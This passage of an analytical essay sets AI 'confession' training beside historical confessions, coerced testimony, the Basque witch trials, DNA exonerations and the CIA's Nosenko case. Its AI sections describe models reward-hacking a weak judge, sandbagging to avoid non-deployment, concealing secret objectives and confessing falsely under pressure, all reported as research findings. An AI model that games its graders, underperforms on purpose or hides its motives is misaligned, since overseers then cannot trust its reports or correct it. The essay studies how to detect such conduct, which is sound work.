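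1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession. The model lists every instruction it should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether its answer followed each of them, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions.
3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score never changes the score for the answer.

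A model that cheats and confesses therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for confessing. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, compares this to a tip line where a culprit can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he gained from the offence.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%. The confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought, so they might remain useful if models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

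In one experiment, the researchers used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted these labels. As training went on, the answers seemed to improve while getting worse. But under the same judge, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

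A separate reward for admitting failure is probably worth having, because honesty about failure can drift when nothing in training depends on it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted its failures and trained it 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 resulting models solved similar shares of the puzzles (34% to 49%), but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers were enough to produce a similar spread.

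However, OpenAI's method removes only one penalty. OpenAI wants to use confessions to monitor models and find faults in them, so it may well retrain a model because of what it has confessed. The Eastern churches forbid this kind of use. The prospect of retraining makes no difference to a model that writes whatever earned reward in training, but a model that wanted to keep a hidden aim would have a reason not to confess it, much like the Italian penitent who knew that the Inquisition would hear about her brother.

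The answer and the confession also come from the same weights, so training one can change the other even though their rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers switch off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter then cannot affect the answers, though training the model's answers could still affect the reporter.

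### Whether the truth earns more

The method's main assumption is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a lie that will convince the judge. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a cheat, so it earns more reward by cheating. When it writes the confession, it could try to trick the judge too, again with a 50% chance of success. Or it could show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, the model earns more reward by telling the truth.

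Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison, though on ordinary answers and not confessions. They showed small models Python functions, half of which had a bug. A model could answer that a function was buggy and give an input on which it failed, which a program could check. It could also answer that the function was correct, and the reward paid for this without checking. Calling a buggy function correct is therefore a bluff that always pays, like a false claim of good behaviour that the judge always believes. If the bluff pays *b*, a valid bug report pays *r*, and the model succeeds in producing a valid one with probability *p*, honesty should survive training when

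*p* × *r* > *b*

One of their models could at first support 73.5% of its bug reports with a valid example, so the reward for a valid report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. They tested seven combinations of model and task, with tasks that included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while runs well below it generally did. A model that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles still represented the truth, because a probe could read it from the activations.

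Rewarding honesty more did not always help. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both models tested on code called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards admissions too generously might likewise get a model that confesses to things it has not done.

The comparison is much less favourable when misconduct is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If it confesses only to a few small faults, the judge might notice the omission one time in 1,000. If it explains the tampering, the judge might misunderstand and mark the explanation as inaccurate one time in 20. The model would then earn more reward by leaving the tampering out. OpenAI's researchers say they are exploring stronger judges and heavy penalties for concealed tampering, which should help unless the model can reliably predict what the judge will miss.

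It is also unclear how much OpenAI's training improved honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and among the confessions it missed before and after, the researchers found none in which it had left something out on purpose. The training may mostly have made the reports more thorough. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but perhaps little reason to lie about it afterwards.

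A small-scale reproduction with Qwen3-8B added pressure to lie. The confessions stayed honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against the model. When the instructions ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had more success with a model ordered to keep a secret. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, followed by a truthful reply about whether the answer was correct. Then they gave the model longer tasks with a secret instruction that it was told not to reveal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly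 always admitted it, and when there was no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one in no more than 1% of runs. It still carried out the secret instructions as often as before. However, the model only had to report an objective written in its instructions. An aim picked up in training might be harder for a model to describe.

This training also made the model less accurate. In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that a model trained this way gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer correctly. Training on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones lowered the figure to 11%, close to the untrained model's 9%, but the honesty then carried over poorly. In one test, they told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. The model trained on invented mistakes confessed 48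 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than with no training. The two explanations they tested did not account for this.

### What a model leaves out

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. The work with small open models also suggests confusion. Before any confession training, most of their false reports about sentence lengths disappeared when the prompt made them number every word.

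*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often cheating models notice what they are doing. The benchmark offers AI agents optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and two judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 681 runs. In 59% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut in its writing or questioned whether the method was valid. It often then presented the shortcut as a success. In the other 41%, the writing does not show whether the agent missed the problem or chose not to mention it.

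A model can also admit what it did without admitting why. When Barak and colleagues improved the training, the model generally became more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction. But its confessions got worse on a sandbagging test, in which it reads that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers call these cases borderline, but the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an honest mistake, and the Council of Trent would have required a penitent to state it.

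An examiner who asks about motives directly risks suggesting one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) asked 14 models with planted behaviours three questions, and the confession rates varied greatly with the question. A control model with no planted behaviour also confessed to a specific and sinister goal, whose details came largely from the wording of the question. Following Robert of Flamborough's rule would have prevented some of this suggestion.

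Yet a general invitation to confess can miss a problem that the model would recognise if asked about it directly. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave the model gpt-5.6-sol 100 logs of an AI agent's work. In each, the agent had sent a database query that never returned, and the user then asked a question that only the missing results could answer. Rocchia had the model answer and add a structured report with a section for anything unresolved. Only 30 reports mentioned the missing results, and in all 30 cases the answer mentioned them too. The other 70 reports stated that nothing remained open. When Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs he tried. The study did not test OpenAI's method, because Rocchia had not trained the model to confess and it wrote the report in the same reply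 as the answer.

Rocchia also made a matching version of each log in which the query did return. All 100 reports on these versions stated that nothing remained open, compared with 70% of the reports on logs with missing results. The likelihood ratio of such a statement is therefore 0.7, and an examiner who began with a 10% suspicion that something was missing should lower it only to about 7%. An admission is much stronger evidence, since no report mentioned missing results when there were none. To learn more from a denial, the examiner has to ask about the particular fault. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer every such question honestly and never mention a fault the examiner had not thought of.

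## Forcing confession, and checking whether it is true

A confessor had to believe what a penitent chose to tell him, but a judge could force a suspect to say more. From about 1250 to 1750, criminal courts in much of continental Europe routinely used torture to do this. The lawyers who regulated torture knew that people in pain say false things, and they wrote rules to separate true confessions from false ones.

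### Half proof and full proof

*Torture and Plea Bargaining* (Langbein, 1978) traces the practice of forcing confessions to an attempt to protect the innocent. Courts had settled hard cases by ordeal, such as making the accused carry hot iron and leaving God to show whether he was guilty. The Church effectively ended ordeals in 1215, at the same council that made yearly confession a duty. The Italian lawyers who designed a replacement wanted human judges to be just as certain. A court could convict someone of a serious crime only if two unimpeachable eyewitnesses had seen it or the accused confessed voluntarily.

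Circumstantial evidence was never enough for a conviction. Neighbours might see a man run from a murdered man's house, and officers might find him with a bloody dagger and the stolen goods, but the court could not convict him if nobody had seen the stabbing and he denied it.

This rule also protected anyone who killed in private and kept quiet. Judges could not easily avoid the need for two witnesses, so they sought confessions instead. They could order torture once they had a "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. In Langbein's example, the suspect's possession of the dagger is a quarter proof and his possession of the stolen goods is another quarter. Adding fractions like this could mislead a judge. If the suspect had bought a sack containing both items from the real killer, the second item would add almost nothing to the first as evidence.

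Other rules dealt with the confession itself:

- The suspect had to repeat it a day or so later, away from the torture chamber.
- The examiner could not suggest the answers he wanted.
- The suspect had to supply details that, in the words of the German criminal code of 1532, "no innocent person can know".
- The court had to check those details where it could. If he said he had buried the dagger under an old oak, someone had to go and dig.
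- A suspect who endured torture without confessing had "purged" the evidence against him, and the court was supposed to release him unless new evidence turned up.

Digging for the dagger was an excellent test. Suppose a guilty man who confesses names the right place nine times in ten, and an innocent man guesses it once in 1,000. Finding the dagger there is then 900 times as likely if the man is guilty as if he is innocent (a likelihood ratio of 900), however the court got him to talk. This holds only if an innocent man could not have learned the place some other way.

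### How the safeguards failed

A suspect who withdrew his confession at the second hearing could be sent back to the torture chamber. Suspects soon learned to repeat their confessions "freely", so the repetition showed little beyond their fear of more pain. Langbein writes that torture tests how much pain a person can endure rather than whether he is truthful. An innocent person who could not bear the pain might confess, and a guilty person who could bear it might not.

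Examiners also supplied answers, sometimes by accident, and later readers of the record could not always tell. An innocent suspect might know real details because he had found the body or heard the neighbours talk. Some courts checked confessions carelessly or not at all.

Critics had pointed this out since the Middle Ages. Langbein thinks judicial torture survived anyway because the courts required so much proof that they could not do without confessions. He compares torture with American plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter punishment to a defendant who admits guilt and gives up his trial. In some places in the 1970s, guilty pleas made up as many as 99% of serious convictions. Extra years in prison are a much milder threat than the rack, but in plea bargaining too, a court accepts an admission made under pressure instead of testing the evidence.

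### Hassner's study of the Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition kept detailed records of its use of torture, whereas most governments that torture hide theirs. The political scientist Ron Hassner has used these records to study whether torture produced true information. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), he reports that it often did. He found that witnesses who were tortured and witnesses who were not gave matching information about collaborators, places, events and religious practices. The inquisitors were still sceptical of testimony given under torture.

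*Corroborative Torture* (Hassner, 2022) follows trials in Mexico City between 1594 and 1601 of nominal Christians who secretly practised Judaism. Inquisitors first used torture to discover who belonged to the network. In a second wave of trials, they used torture eleven times to corroborate information they already had.

Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?*, a review of Hassner's book, explains how the inquisitors tried to avoid contaminating a confession. They investigated practices that neighbours could have seen, such as keeping the Jewish Sabbath. They collected testimony first, then told the prisoner to confess without revealing what they wanted to hear, and compared his answers with their files. They sometimes left months or years between sessions. When the evidence was weak and the prisoner did not confess, they often let him go.

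The torture was still severe. The historian François Soyer (2017) describes transcripts in which scribes recorded even the prisoners' screams, with a doctor present who could interrupt. Soyer used such archives to argue against the claim that torture "absolutely" works. According to an article on the History News Network, inquisitors used torture mainly to get confessions from people they already had strong evidence against, and only secondarily to learn about others. Their records are therefore a poor guide to what torture would reveal about an unknown plot.

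Hassner agrees that they offer no support for the "ticking bomb" argument, in which interrogators torture someone to find a bomb before it explodes. An interrogator in a hurry has no time to collect other testimony or check the answers. He concludes that people should oppose torture because it is wrong, rather than rely on the argument that it never works. The reviewer accepts his historical finding but would keep both arguments, since politicians who believe that torture can stop an attack will be tempted to use it.

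The matching testimony is real evidence, but its value depends on how independent the witnesses were. Members of a small community hear the same gossip, and people who answer the same inquisitor hear the same questions. The matches also don't show how many innocent people gave in and confessed, and nobody can count them from the files. When an examiner uses torture to corroborate what he already knows, the answers he can check most easily are those that add least to his files, while a completely new name is much harder to check.

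### Spee's imaginary defendant

In the German witch trials of the early seventeenth century, judges often ignored the old safeguards. The German Jesuit Friedrich Spee attacked these trials in *Cautio Criminalis*, printed at Rinteln in 1631. According to Catholic Answers' *Friedrich von Spee*, the book appeared without his name or permission, and no document supports the tradition that he had long served as confessor to condemned witches in Würzburg.

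*A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an English extract from Spee's book, follows a poor woman he calls Gaia. The judges, whose prince wants trials, need evidence to support a rumour people have spread about her, and they find some whatever she does.

| What the judges consider | One outcome | The opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Her past | A bad life makes witchcraft likely | A good life is a witch's disguise |
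| Her manner when arrested | Fear shows a guilty conscience | Calm is typical of witches |
| Her response to torture | Confession proves guilt | Silence shows that sorcery is protecting her |

Gaia cannot clear herself by arguing either. If she answers every charge, the officials do not record her answers, and they treat her eloquence as further evidence against her. If she confesses during the first stage of torture, they report that she confessed without torture, because they call that stage mild. If she holds out, they torture her again. If she rolls her eyes in pain, they say she is looking for her demon lover, and if she stares, they say she has found him. If she dies, they say the devil broke her neck.

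The judges also demand the names of other witches. According to Spee, the women usually start with dead people, whom they cannot harm, and then name women with bad reputations. Officials leak the names, and the people on the list face the same reasoning, in which fleeing is a sign of guilt and so is staying, because the devil must be holding them there.

Defenders of the trials replied that several prisoners often named the same woman. Spee answered that this was unsurprising when the prisoners had all heard the same rumours or the questioners had suggested her name. The defenders also said that the accused later confessed, and that this showed the accusations were true. But the judges had obtained those confessions by torture too, so they had the same fault as the first ones.

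Their last argument was that there was no other way to find witches. Spee compared this to a priest who has no wine for Mass and decides that vinegar must be suitable because it is all he has. He wanted someone to go through the trial records and ask whether an innocent person could have said everything in them, and he was sure that in most cases one could have.

### Why opposite outcomes cannot both show guilt

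The fault in the judges' reasoning follows from the probability rule for averages. Before they look at Gaia's manner, their suspicion must equal the average of what it would be after seeing fear and after seeing calm, weighted by how likely each is:

P(guilty) = P(fear) × P(guilty if afraid) + P(calm) × P(guilty if calm)

Suppose that witches exist, as the judges believed, and that ten of every 100 women they arrest are guilty. Suppose also that nine of the ten witches and 45 of the 90 innocent women are afraid. Nine of the 54 frightened women are then witches, so fear raises the probability of guilt from 10% to about 17%. Only one of the 46 calm women is a witch, so calm lowers it to about 2%.

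If one of two possible outcomes counts as evidence of guilt, the other must count as evidence of innocence. A judge who expected ten witches among the 100 women, but thought that fear and calm each raised the chance of guilt to 17%, would have to expect 17 witches before he had looked at anyone, which contradicts his first estimate.

The two possible results of a check need not count equally. Finding the dagger under the oak would be strong evidence against a man, while not finding it might help him only slightly, since he could have lied about the place. Opposite signs can also both be suspicious if there is ordinary behaviour between them. A customs officer may reasonably suspect both travellers who avoid his eyes and travellers who stare at him, as long as he becomes less suspicious of those who look at him normally, but Gaia had no equivalent normal way to behave.

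The old law had partly respected this rule, because a suspect who stayed silent under torture had cleared the evidence against him. Spee complained that the witch judges no longer allowed suspects to clear themselves this way. An examiner can guard against the same mistake by writing down what each result would mean before testing. Doing so would have exposed the theory of Soviet deception that CIA officers later defended against all evidence.

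### Salazar's audit of the Basque witches

Some Spanish inquisitors had checked a large set of confessions twenty years before Spee wrote. In December 1608 a woman who had been caught up in witch-hunts in France visited her family in Zugarramurdi, a village in Navarre near the border. She accused a twenty-year-old neighbour, María de Jureteguía, of being a witch. The accusations spread, and in November 1610 the Inquisition's tribunal at Logroño sentenced 31 people. It had six of them burned alive and five, who had already died, burned in effigy.

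Alonso de Salazar Frías, the most junior of the tribunal's three inquisitors, had voted against executing the main suspect because he thought the proof insufficient, and had proposed torturing her instead. In 1611 the Suprema, the Inquisition's governing council, sent him through the region with an edict of grace, which offered pardon to witches who confessed.

*Los documentos de Alonso de Salazar Frías* (Henningsen, 2020) describes the papers from this journey. In about eight months Salazar dealt with 1,802 people, of whom 1,384 were girls under 12 or boys under 14. His records filled about 5,000 sheets, and he included about 400 references to them in his main report so that others could check his conclusions.

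He looked for claims he could test. He questioned 36 people from nine supposed witches' gatherings one at a time, and asked them to point out where they had met and where the devil's throne had stood. Their answers disagreed in almost every case. The test could have gone against the suspects. If several people had separately pointed to the same bare patch of a field, their agreement would have been hard to explain away.

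People had also handed over 22 pots of ointments, powders and supposed poisons. Salazar had the contents inspected by doctors and pharmacists and tested on animals and on one of the supposed witches. They were all harmless. The people who had produced the pots later admitted making up the contents to satisfy their persecutors.

Salazar looked for physical traces of the gatherings as well. Some children said they had attended one on St John's Eve, but his secretaries had been there that night and had seen nothing. Midwives examined girls who said they had slept with the devil and reported that they were virgins. Catalina de Sastrearena, who was seventeen, said that in the middle of a sermon she had been carried off to a gathering. She had not heard a word of the sermon, but nobody in the church had noticed her leave. She may well have believed her own story, so an examiner looking only for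 liars would have misjudged her.

Salazar also investigated how the confessions came about. María Martín de Legara, a servant, had confessed in 1609 and named 66 neighbours and acquaintances. She now told him that her master, the parish priest of Lesaca, had threatened her and coached her on what to say. Other testimony described similar pressure. A Jesuit visitor reported that adults gave hungry children food for telling the right stories and frightened others with cauldrons of boiling water. One father held a knife to his daughter's chest and told her to confess falsely so that she would go free.

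Only 81 people withdrew their confessions. Salazar thought many more would have if they had been sure of escaping punishment, and for the first weeks of the journey he had to turn away people who wanted to withdraw theirs because he had no authority to hear them. When retracting a confession is dangerous, a low number of retractions is weak evidence that the confessions are true.

In 1613 Salazar criticised the tribunal's own records, including those he had helped to make. The inquisitors had left out contradictions and their repeated promises to free prisoners who confessed, and had written down only the final version of each answer. One man had said he saw the three inquisitors at a witches' gathering, which they knew was false, and then changed his story to say that he had seen only their likenesses. The inquisitors had also left out that a jailer overheard María de Jureteguía telling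 her aunt that she would never get out unless she made a false confession. If other tribunals edited their records in the same way, some of the agreement that Hassner found may have been created by the scribes.

Salazar's two colleagues replied that witchcraft was a secret crime, so a court should accept weaker proof. Salazar answered that the evidence was doubtful even by a weaker standard. Secrecy can explain why there is little evidence of a crime, but a lack of evidence is not a reason to believe the crime happened.

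Salazar did not deny that witchcraft was possible, but he reported finding no proof of it in any of these cases. He also noticed that witches appeared where people were talking about them. Preachers had described the gatherings in such vivid detail that a child could give a full account without having been to one. The bishop of Pamplona had asked how so many people could have been witches for years without anyone suspecting it until the trials began in France.

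On 29 August 1614 the Suprema issued new instructions in 32 articles, based largely on Salazar's reports. It told inquisitors to look for natural causes of deaths and ruined crops, find out whether anyone had pressured a witness, and record contradictions and retractions. It did not adopt his proposal to prosecute three local officials for abusing their positions. Henningsen says Spain stopped burning witches about a century before the rest of Europe, though Salazar still reported burnings by local secular judges in 1617 and 1623.

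### Confessions that DNA disproved

Salazar could show that the evidence for a confession was worthless, but he could seldom prove that the confession was false. DNA testing often can. By 2020 the Innocence Project, an American legal charity, had counted 375 people whom DNA had cleared since 1989. False confessions had contributed to about 29% of their convictions. The figure covers only known wrongful convictions, mostly for rape and murder, in which biological evidence had survived, so it does not measure how often confessions in general are false. But these cases show that innocent people confess to very serious crimes without judicial torture.

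By 2015 the law professor Brandon Garrett had found 66 false confessions in DNA exoneration cases, and 62 of them reportedly contained details that only the criminal should have known. Police had probably revealed the details during questioning, often without realising it. The German code of 1532 would have treated those details as evidence that a confession was true. If nearly all confessions, true or false, contain such details, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and they barely help to tell the two apart. They are useful only when a complete recording shows that the suspect mentioned them first.

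Earl Washington, a Virginia farmhand with an intellectual disability, confessed in 1983 to the rape and murder of Rebecca Williams. At first he said she was Black and that he had stabbed her two or three times. She was white and had been stabbed 38 times. Officers corrected him through leading questions. He also said a shirt found at the scene was his. In 1985 he came within nine days of execution. The governor pardoned him in 2000 after DNA tests.

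A confession can also affect the evidence meant to confirm it. In 2012 the psychologist Saul Kassin and colleagues studied 59 DNA cases with false confessions and found at least one other kind of error in 78% of them, most often in forensic science. The confession usually came before the other errors. A laboratory analyst who knows the suspect has confessed may see a match in an unclear sample, and a hesitant eyewitness may become certain. The jury then hears several pieces of evidence that all depend partly on the confession.

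Recording interviews from start to finish and keeping news of the confession from the laboratory would prevent some of this. *The Case for the Abolition of Criminal Confessions* (2020) argues that courts should stop admitting confessions as evidence, while police continue to question suspects. Presumably officers could still use what a suspect says to find the dagger, but the prosecution would have to rely on the dagger itself. Excluding confessions would prevent some wrongful convictions, but it would also free some guilty people whose true confessions lead to no other evidence.

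### Checking a model's admission

AI models also confess falsely, as Llama 3.3 70B did in AISI's tests. They may take the details of their confession from the question. Removing the penalty for a truthful confession does not stop a model from agreeing to a false accusation.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model writes worse code for one company. The model denies this ten times, but the auditor keeps pressing, and on the eleventh attempt it agrees and gives a detailed motive. The detail adds little evidence that the admission is true, since the model has probably read many stories about scheming AIs, much as the Basque children had heard many sermons about witches. The auditor's report should include the ten denials along with the admission.

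The auditor can then look for the equivalent of the dagger. In new conversations that do not mention the accusation, he has the model write 200 programs for the company and 200 similar ones for other customers. A reviewer who does not know which programs are which checks them for faults. If 30% of the company's programs are faulty and only 10% of the others are, the auditor has strong evidence, independent of the confession, that the model writes faulty code more often for the company. If both figures are 10%, he has no support for the admission and should suspect that his questions produced it. He should also press an ordinary model in the same way, to see how often it makes the same admission.

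This check does not show why the code is worse. The company's programs might use an unusual programming language, so the auditor would need to compare closely matched tasks before treating the difference as deliberate. He would still need separate evidence of the confessed motive.

Some admissions cannot be tested directly, such as a model's statement that it has a hidden aim and would act on it only after gaining control of a large system. An auditor cannot safely give the model that control, and he may be unable to simulate it convincingly. He can look for related behaviour in smaller tasks or search the training data for a likely source of the aim. If he finds nothing, the admission may still justify limiting the model's access while he investigates, but it does not establish that the aim exists.

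He also has to decide beforehand how a denial or good behaviour would change his view. Either may be very weak evidence of innocence, especially if the model suspects a test. But if he counts an admission as evidence of a hidden aim, he cannot also count a denial as evidence of one.

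## Weighing the evidence on one disputed source

CIA officers confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector, for more than three years in the hope that he would confess to being a Soviet plant. He never did, so they had to judge him on the rest of the evidence. Between 1967 and 1981 they wrote six major studies of the case. The first two concluded that he was a plant, and the other four that he was genuine.

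Richards Heuer reviewed all six in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). The article was classified secret at the time, and Clark reproduces it on an internet forum in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*. Heuer found that CIA officers had used five criteria for detecting deception. They tended to choose the one that suited their jobs, and their choice largely determined what evidence they looked for and what they concluded. Heuer was not neutral, having first believed that Nosenko was a plant and later changed his mind. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the CIA's own journal, he feared by 1975 that his position on the case would block his career in operations.

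### From Geneva to a cell

In June 1962 Nosenko, a 34-year-old officer in the KGB's internal counterintelligence branch, was in Geneva as security officer to a Soviet disarmament delegation. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) describes how he offered the CIA information in exchange for about $250, which he needed to replace missing funds. One of his leads exposed a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. The CIA officers who met him cabled Washington that he had conclusively proved his bona fides, and he went home to his wife and child.

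One of those officers, Tennent Bagley, then read what Anatoliy Golitsyn had told the CIA. Golitsyn had defected from the KGB six months earlier and expected it to send a false defector to discredit him. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, shared his suspicions. Bagley was soon building a case that Nosenko was the false defector. (He later denied that he had ever thought Nosenko genuine.)

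Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964, two months after Lee Harvey Oswald assassinated President Kennedy. Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union, and Nosenko said he had been the KGB officer responsible for Oswald's file. He told the CIA that the KGB had nothing to do with the murder, and asked to defect at once.

The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States and locked him up in April. Before his first polygraph test, someone told the examiner that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. From August 1965 the CIA kept him in near-total isolation in a specially built unit. He admitted lying about his rank and some other personal matters, but he did not admit that he was working for the KGB. Officers considered drugging him, but Richard Helms, the CIA's director, forbade it. Helms considered handing him back to the Soviets.

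In August 1966 Helms gave the CIA's Soviet division 60 days to finish the case. The division missed the deadline, and in February 1967 Bagley submitted an 835-page report that colleagues called the Thousand Pager. Helms then gave the case to the CIA's Office of Security, where an officer named Bruce Solie questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and judged him genuine. In March 1969 the CIA began paying Nosenko as a consultant. Helms had given Bagley a medal for exposing Nosenko, and about four years later he gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

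### Motive

Some officers began by asking what the KGB could gain from a false defector. In the early 1960s, they could easily imagine him protecting a Soviet agent, or mole, inside the CIA. Kim Philby and George Blake had both spied for the Soviets inside British intelligence, and Heinz Felfe, who directed West German counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, had been a KGB agent. The Soviets had also caught two of the CIA's best sources in their military intelligence service, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovsky in 1962. A mole could have betrayed them both, and the KGB would have wanted to protect him by supplying another explanation for their capture.

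Nosenko explained Popov's exposure by saying that a maid had put a special powder on an American diplomat's clothes, which let a sensor in the Soviet postal system pick out the letters the diplomat posted for the CIA. Nosenko also reported on about ten operations that Golitsyn had already described, although the two men had worked in different branches of the KGB. This overlap looked like an attempt to divert the CIA from Golitsyn's leads.

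Angleton's wartime experience made the theory more convincing. He knew how much the Double-Cross System had depended on intercepted German messages. He reasoned that the KGB would need similar feedback on its own lies and must be getting it from moles in the CIA. By this reasoning, a mole would have told the KGB about Nosenko's meetings in 1962, and the KGB would not have let him travel again unless it controlled him. This made the argument circular, because Nosenko's return to Geneva counted as evidence against him only for someone who already believed in the mole.

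Heuer points out that most people have the motive, means and opportunity to cheat on their taxes, yet do not. Motive shows what could have happened. To infer more, an examiner has to know how often the adversary does such things, and nobody had shown that the KGB sent its own staff officers to the enemy as false defectors. Nobody had suggested a goal that the KGB could not have achieved more easily, either. The overlap between Nosenko's information and Golitsyn's eventually counted in Nosenko's favour, because in three of the most important shared cases his more detailed information allowed Western services to stop the Soviet operation. Heuer still thought that CIA officers would have been irresponsible not to consider the theory, given what they knew at the time.

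### Anomalies and inconsistencies

Bagley's report mainly listed gaps and contradictions. He expected a genuine defector's story to be coherent, consistent and compatible with known facts, allowing for lapses of memory and accidents. Nosenko did badly by this standard. He gave three different dates for joining the KGB. He said he had been deputy chief of the section working against the American embassy in Moscow in 1960 and 1961, but did not know about some of its operations. He also claimed to have handled surveillance of a hiding place linked to Penkovsky, but by his own account he had already moved to another department by then.

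Some of the contradictions came from the CIA's own records. The senior officer at the 1962 meetings spoke mediocre Russian and took faulty notes. A colleague who was a native speaker later dictated an English version of the poor tape recordings, generally following those notes. Nosenko had described an American sergeant, recruited by the KGB, who repaired code machines. The English version called the man a mechanic, and CIA officers assumed that he fixed cars. When Nosenko corrected the mistake in 1964, they criticised him for changing his story. The chronology in the CIA's 1976 internal study shows that Petr Deryabin, an earlier Soviet defector, reported extensive errors in the transcripts in March 1964, before the CIA locked Nosenko up. Nobody worked out the full effect of the errors until 1968 and 1969.

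Other anomalies came from Nosenko's unusual life. He was the spoiled son of a Soviet minister, got into the KGB through a family friend and kept his job because his mother intervened. He had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism and lied about dates to hide it. His interrogators expected a deputy chief to know everything his chief knew, as an American deputy would, but the Russian word he used, *zamestitel*, can mean little more than an assistant. He probably exaggerated what he knew as well. He may have confused the hiding place with another that the same American had visited earlier.

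Many of these anomalies were about as likely from a genuine defector as from a false one. Some even favoured Nosenko, because the KGB would surely have made a false defector memorise the date he joined and briefed him on operations it knew the CIA had already discovered.

Bagley's supporters could reply that any one discrepancy might be innocent, but hundreds could not all be. Their argument depends on how independent the discrepancies are. Suppose each of 100 discrepancies is only 10% more likely if the source is a plant than if he is a genuine defector, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, which would be overwhelming evidence. If all 100 come from one bad transcript, the combined ratio may be no higher than 1.1. An examiner therefore has to look for common causes before treating a long list of discrepancies as strong evidence.

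In 1968, three officers of the Soviet division who held different views of the case reviewed Bagley's points against Nosenko. They agreed that if any one of them considered an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They easily agreed that most of the points were insignificant, and reduced the list to 14. By January 1969, two of the three judged Nosenko genuine. The third, who had been a leading advocate of the case against him, still thought him a plant but was much less confident. The rule was good because it kept a doubter's strongest points on the list without making everyone answer all of Bagley's 835 pages.

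### Comparison with a trusted source

An examiner can also compare a doubtful source with one he trusts. MI5 could do this when it checked detainees' stories against intercepted German messages. Heuer calls this approach the litmus test, and it provides strong evidence if the trusted source is in fact reliable.

CIA officers were certain that Nosenko was a plant, so they suspected anyone who supported his story. In late 1963, Aleksandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer, gave an American couple visiting Moscow a packet of secret KGB papers for the US embassy. A senior embassy official suspected a trick and returned the papers to the Soviets after the CIA had copied them. Nosenko said that he took part in the hunt for Cherepanov and that the KGB caught and executed him. Cherepanov's papers confirmed Nosenko's account of how the KGB had caught Popov, so the CIA concluded that Cherepanov was part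 of the deception too.

Yuriy Loginov was a KGB "illegal", a spy trained to live abroad under a false identity. He volunteered to work for the CIA in 1961 and later gave it a top secret manual on recruiting Americans. The CIA judged the manual authentic and used it to improve security at American offices abroad. But Loginov also said that he had seen the KGB search Cherepanov's country house, which was next door to Loginov's father's, and that the KGB had canceled one of his missions because of Nosenko's defection. The CIA's Soviet division decided that his job was to make Cherepanov and Nosenko look genuine, and that the KGB had let him hand over the manual to make him believable.

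When the KGB sent Loginov to South Africa, the CIA arranged for the authorities there to arrest him. He spent six months in solitary confinement, and then two CIA officers questioned him for more than three months, but he would not say that the KGB had sent him to deceive them. East Germany then asked for him in a prisoner exchange, and the CIA encouraged this although he begged not to go. At the exchange point in July 1969, he resisted for four hours before his captors forced him over to the waiting KGB officers. Later reports indicated that the Soviets may have executed him. By the time of the exchange, the CIA had accepted that Nosenko was genuine and had been paying him for four months.

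About a dozen sources fell under suspicion in similar ways. The CIA had reversed its verdict on Nosenko, but it had not reviewed in time every judgment that depended on the original verdict.

### The cost to the adversary

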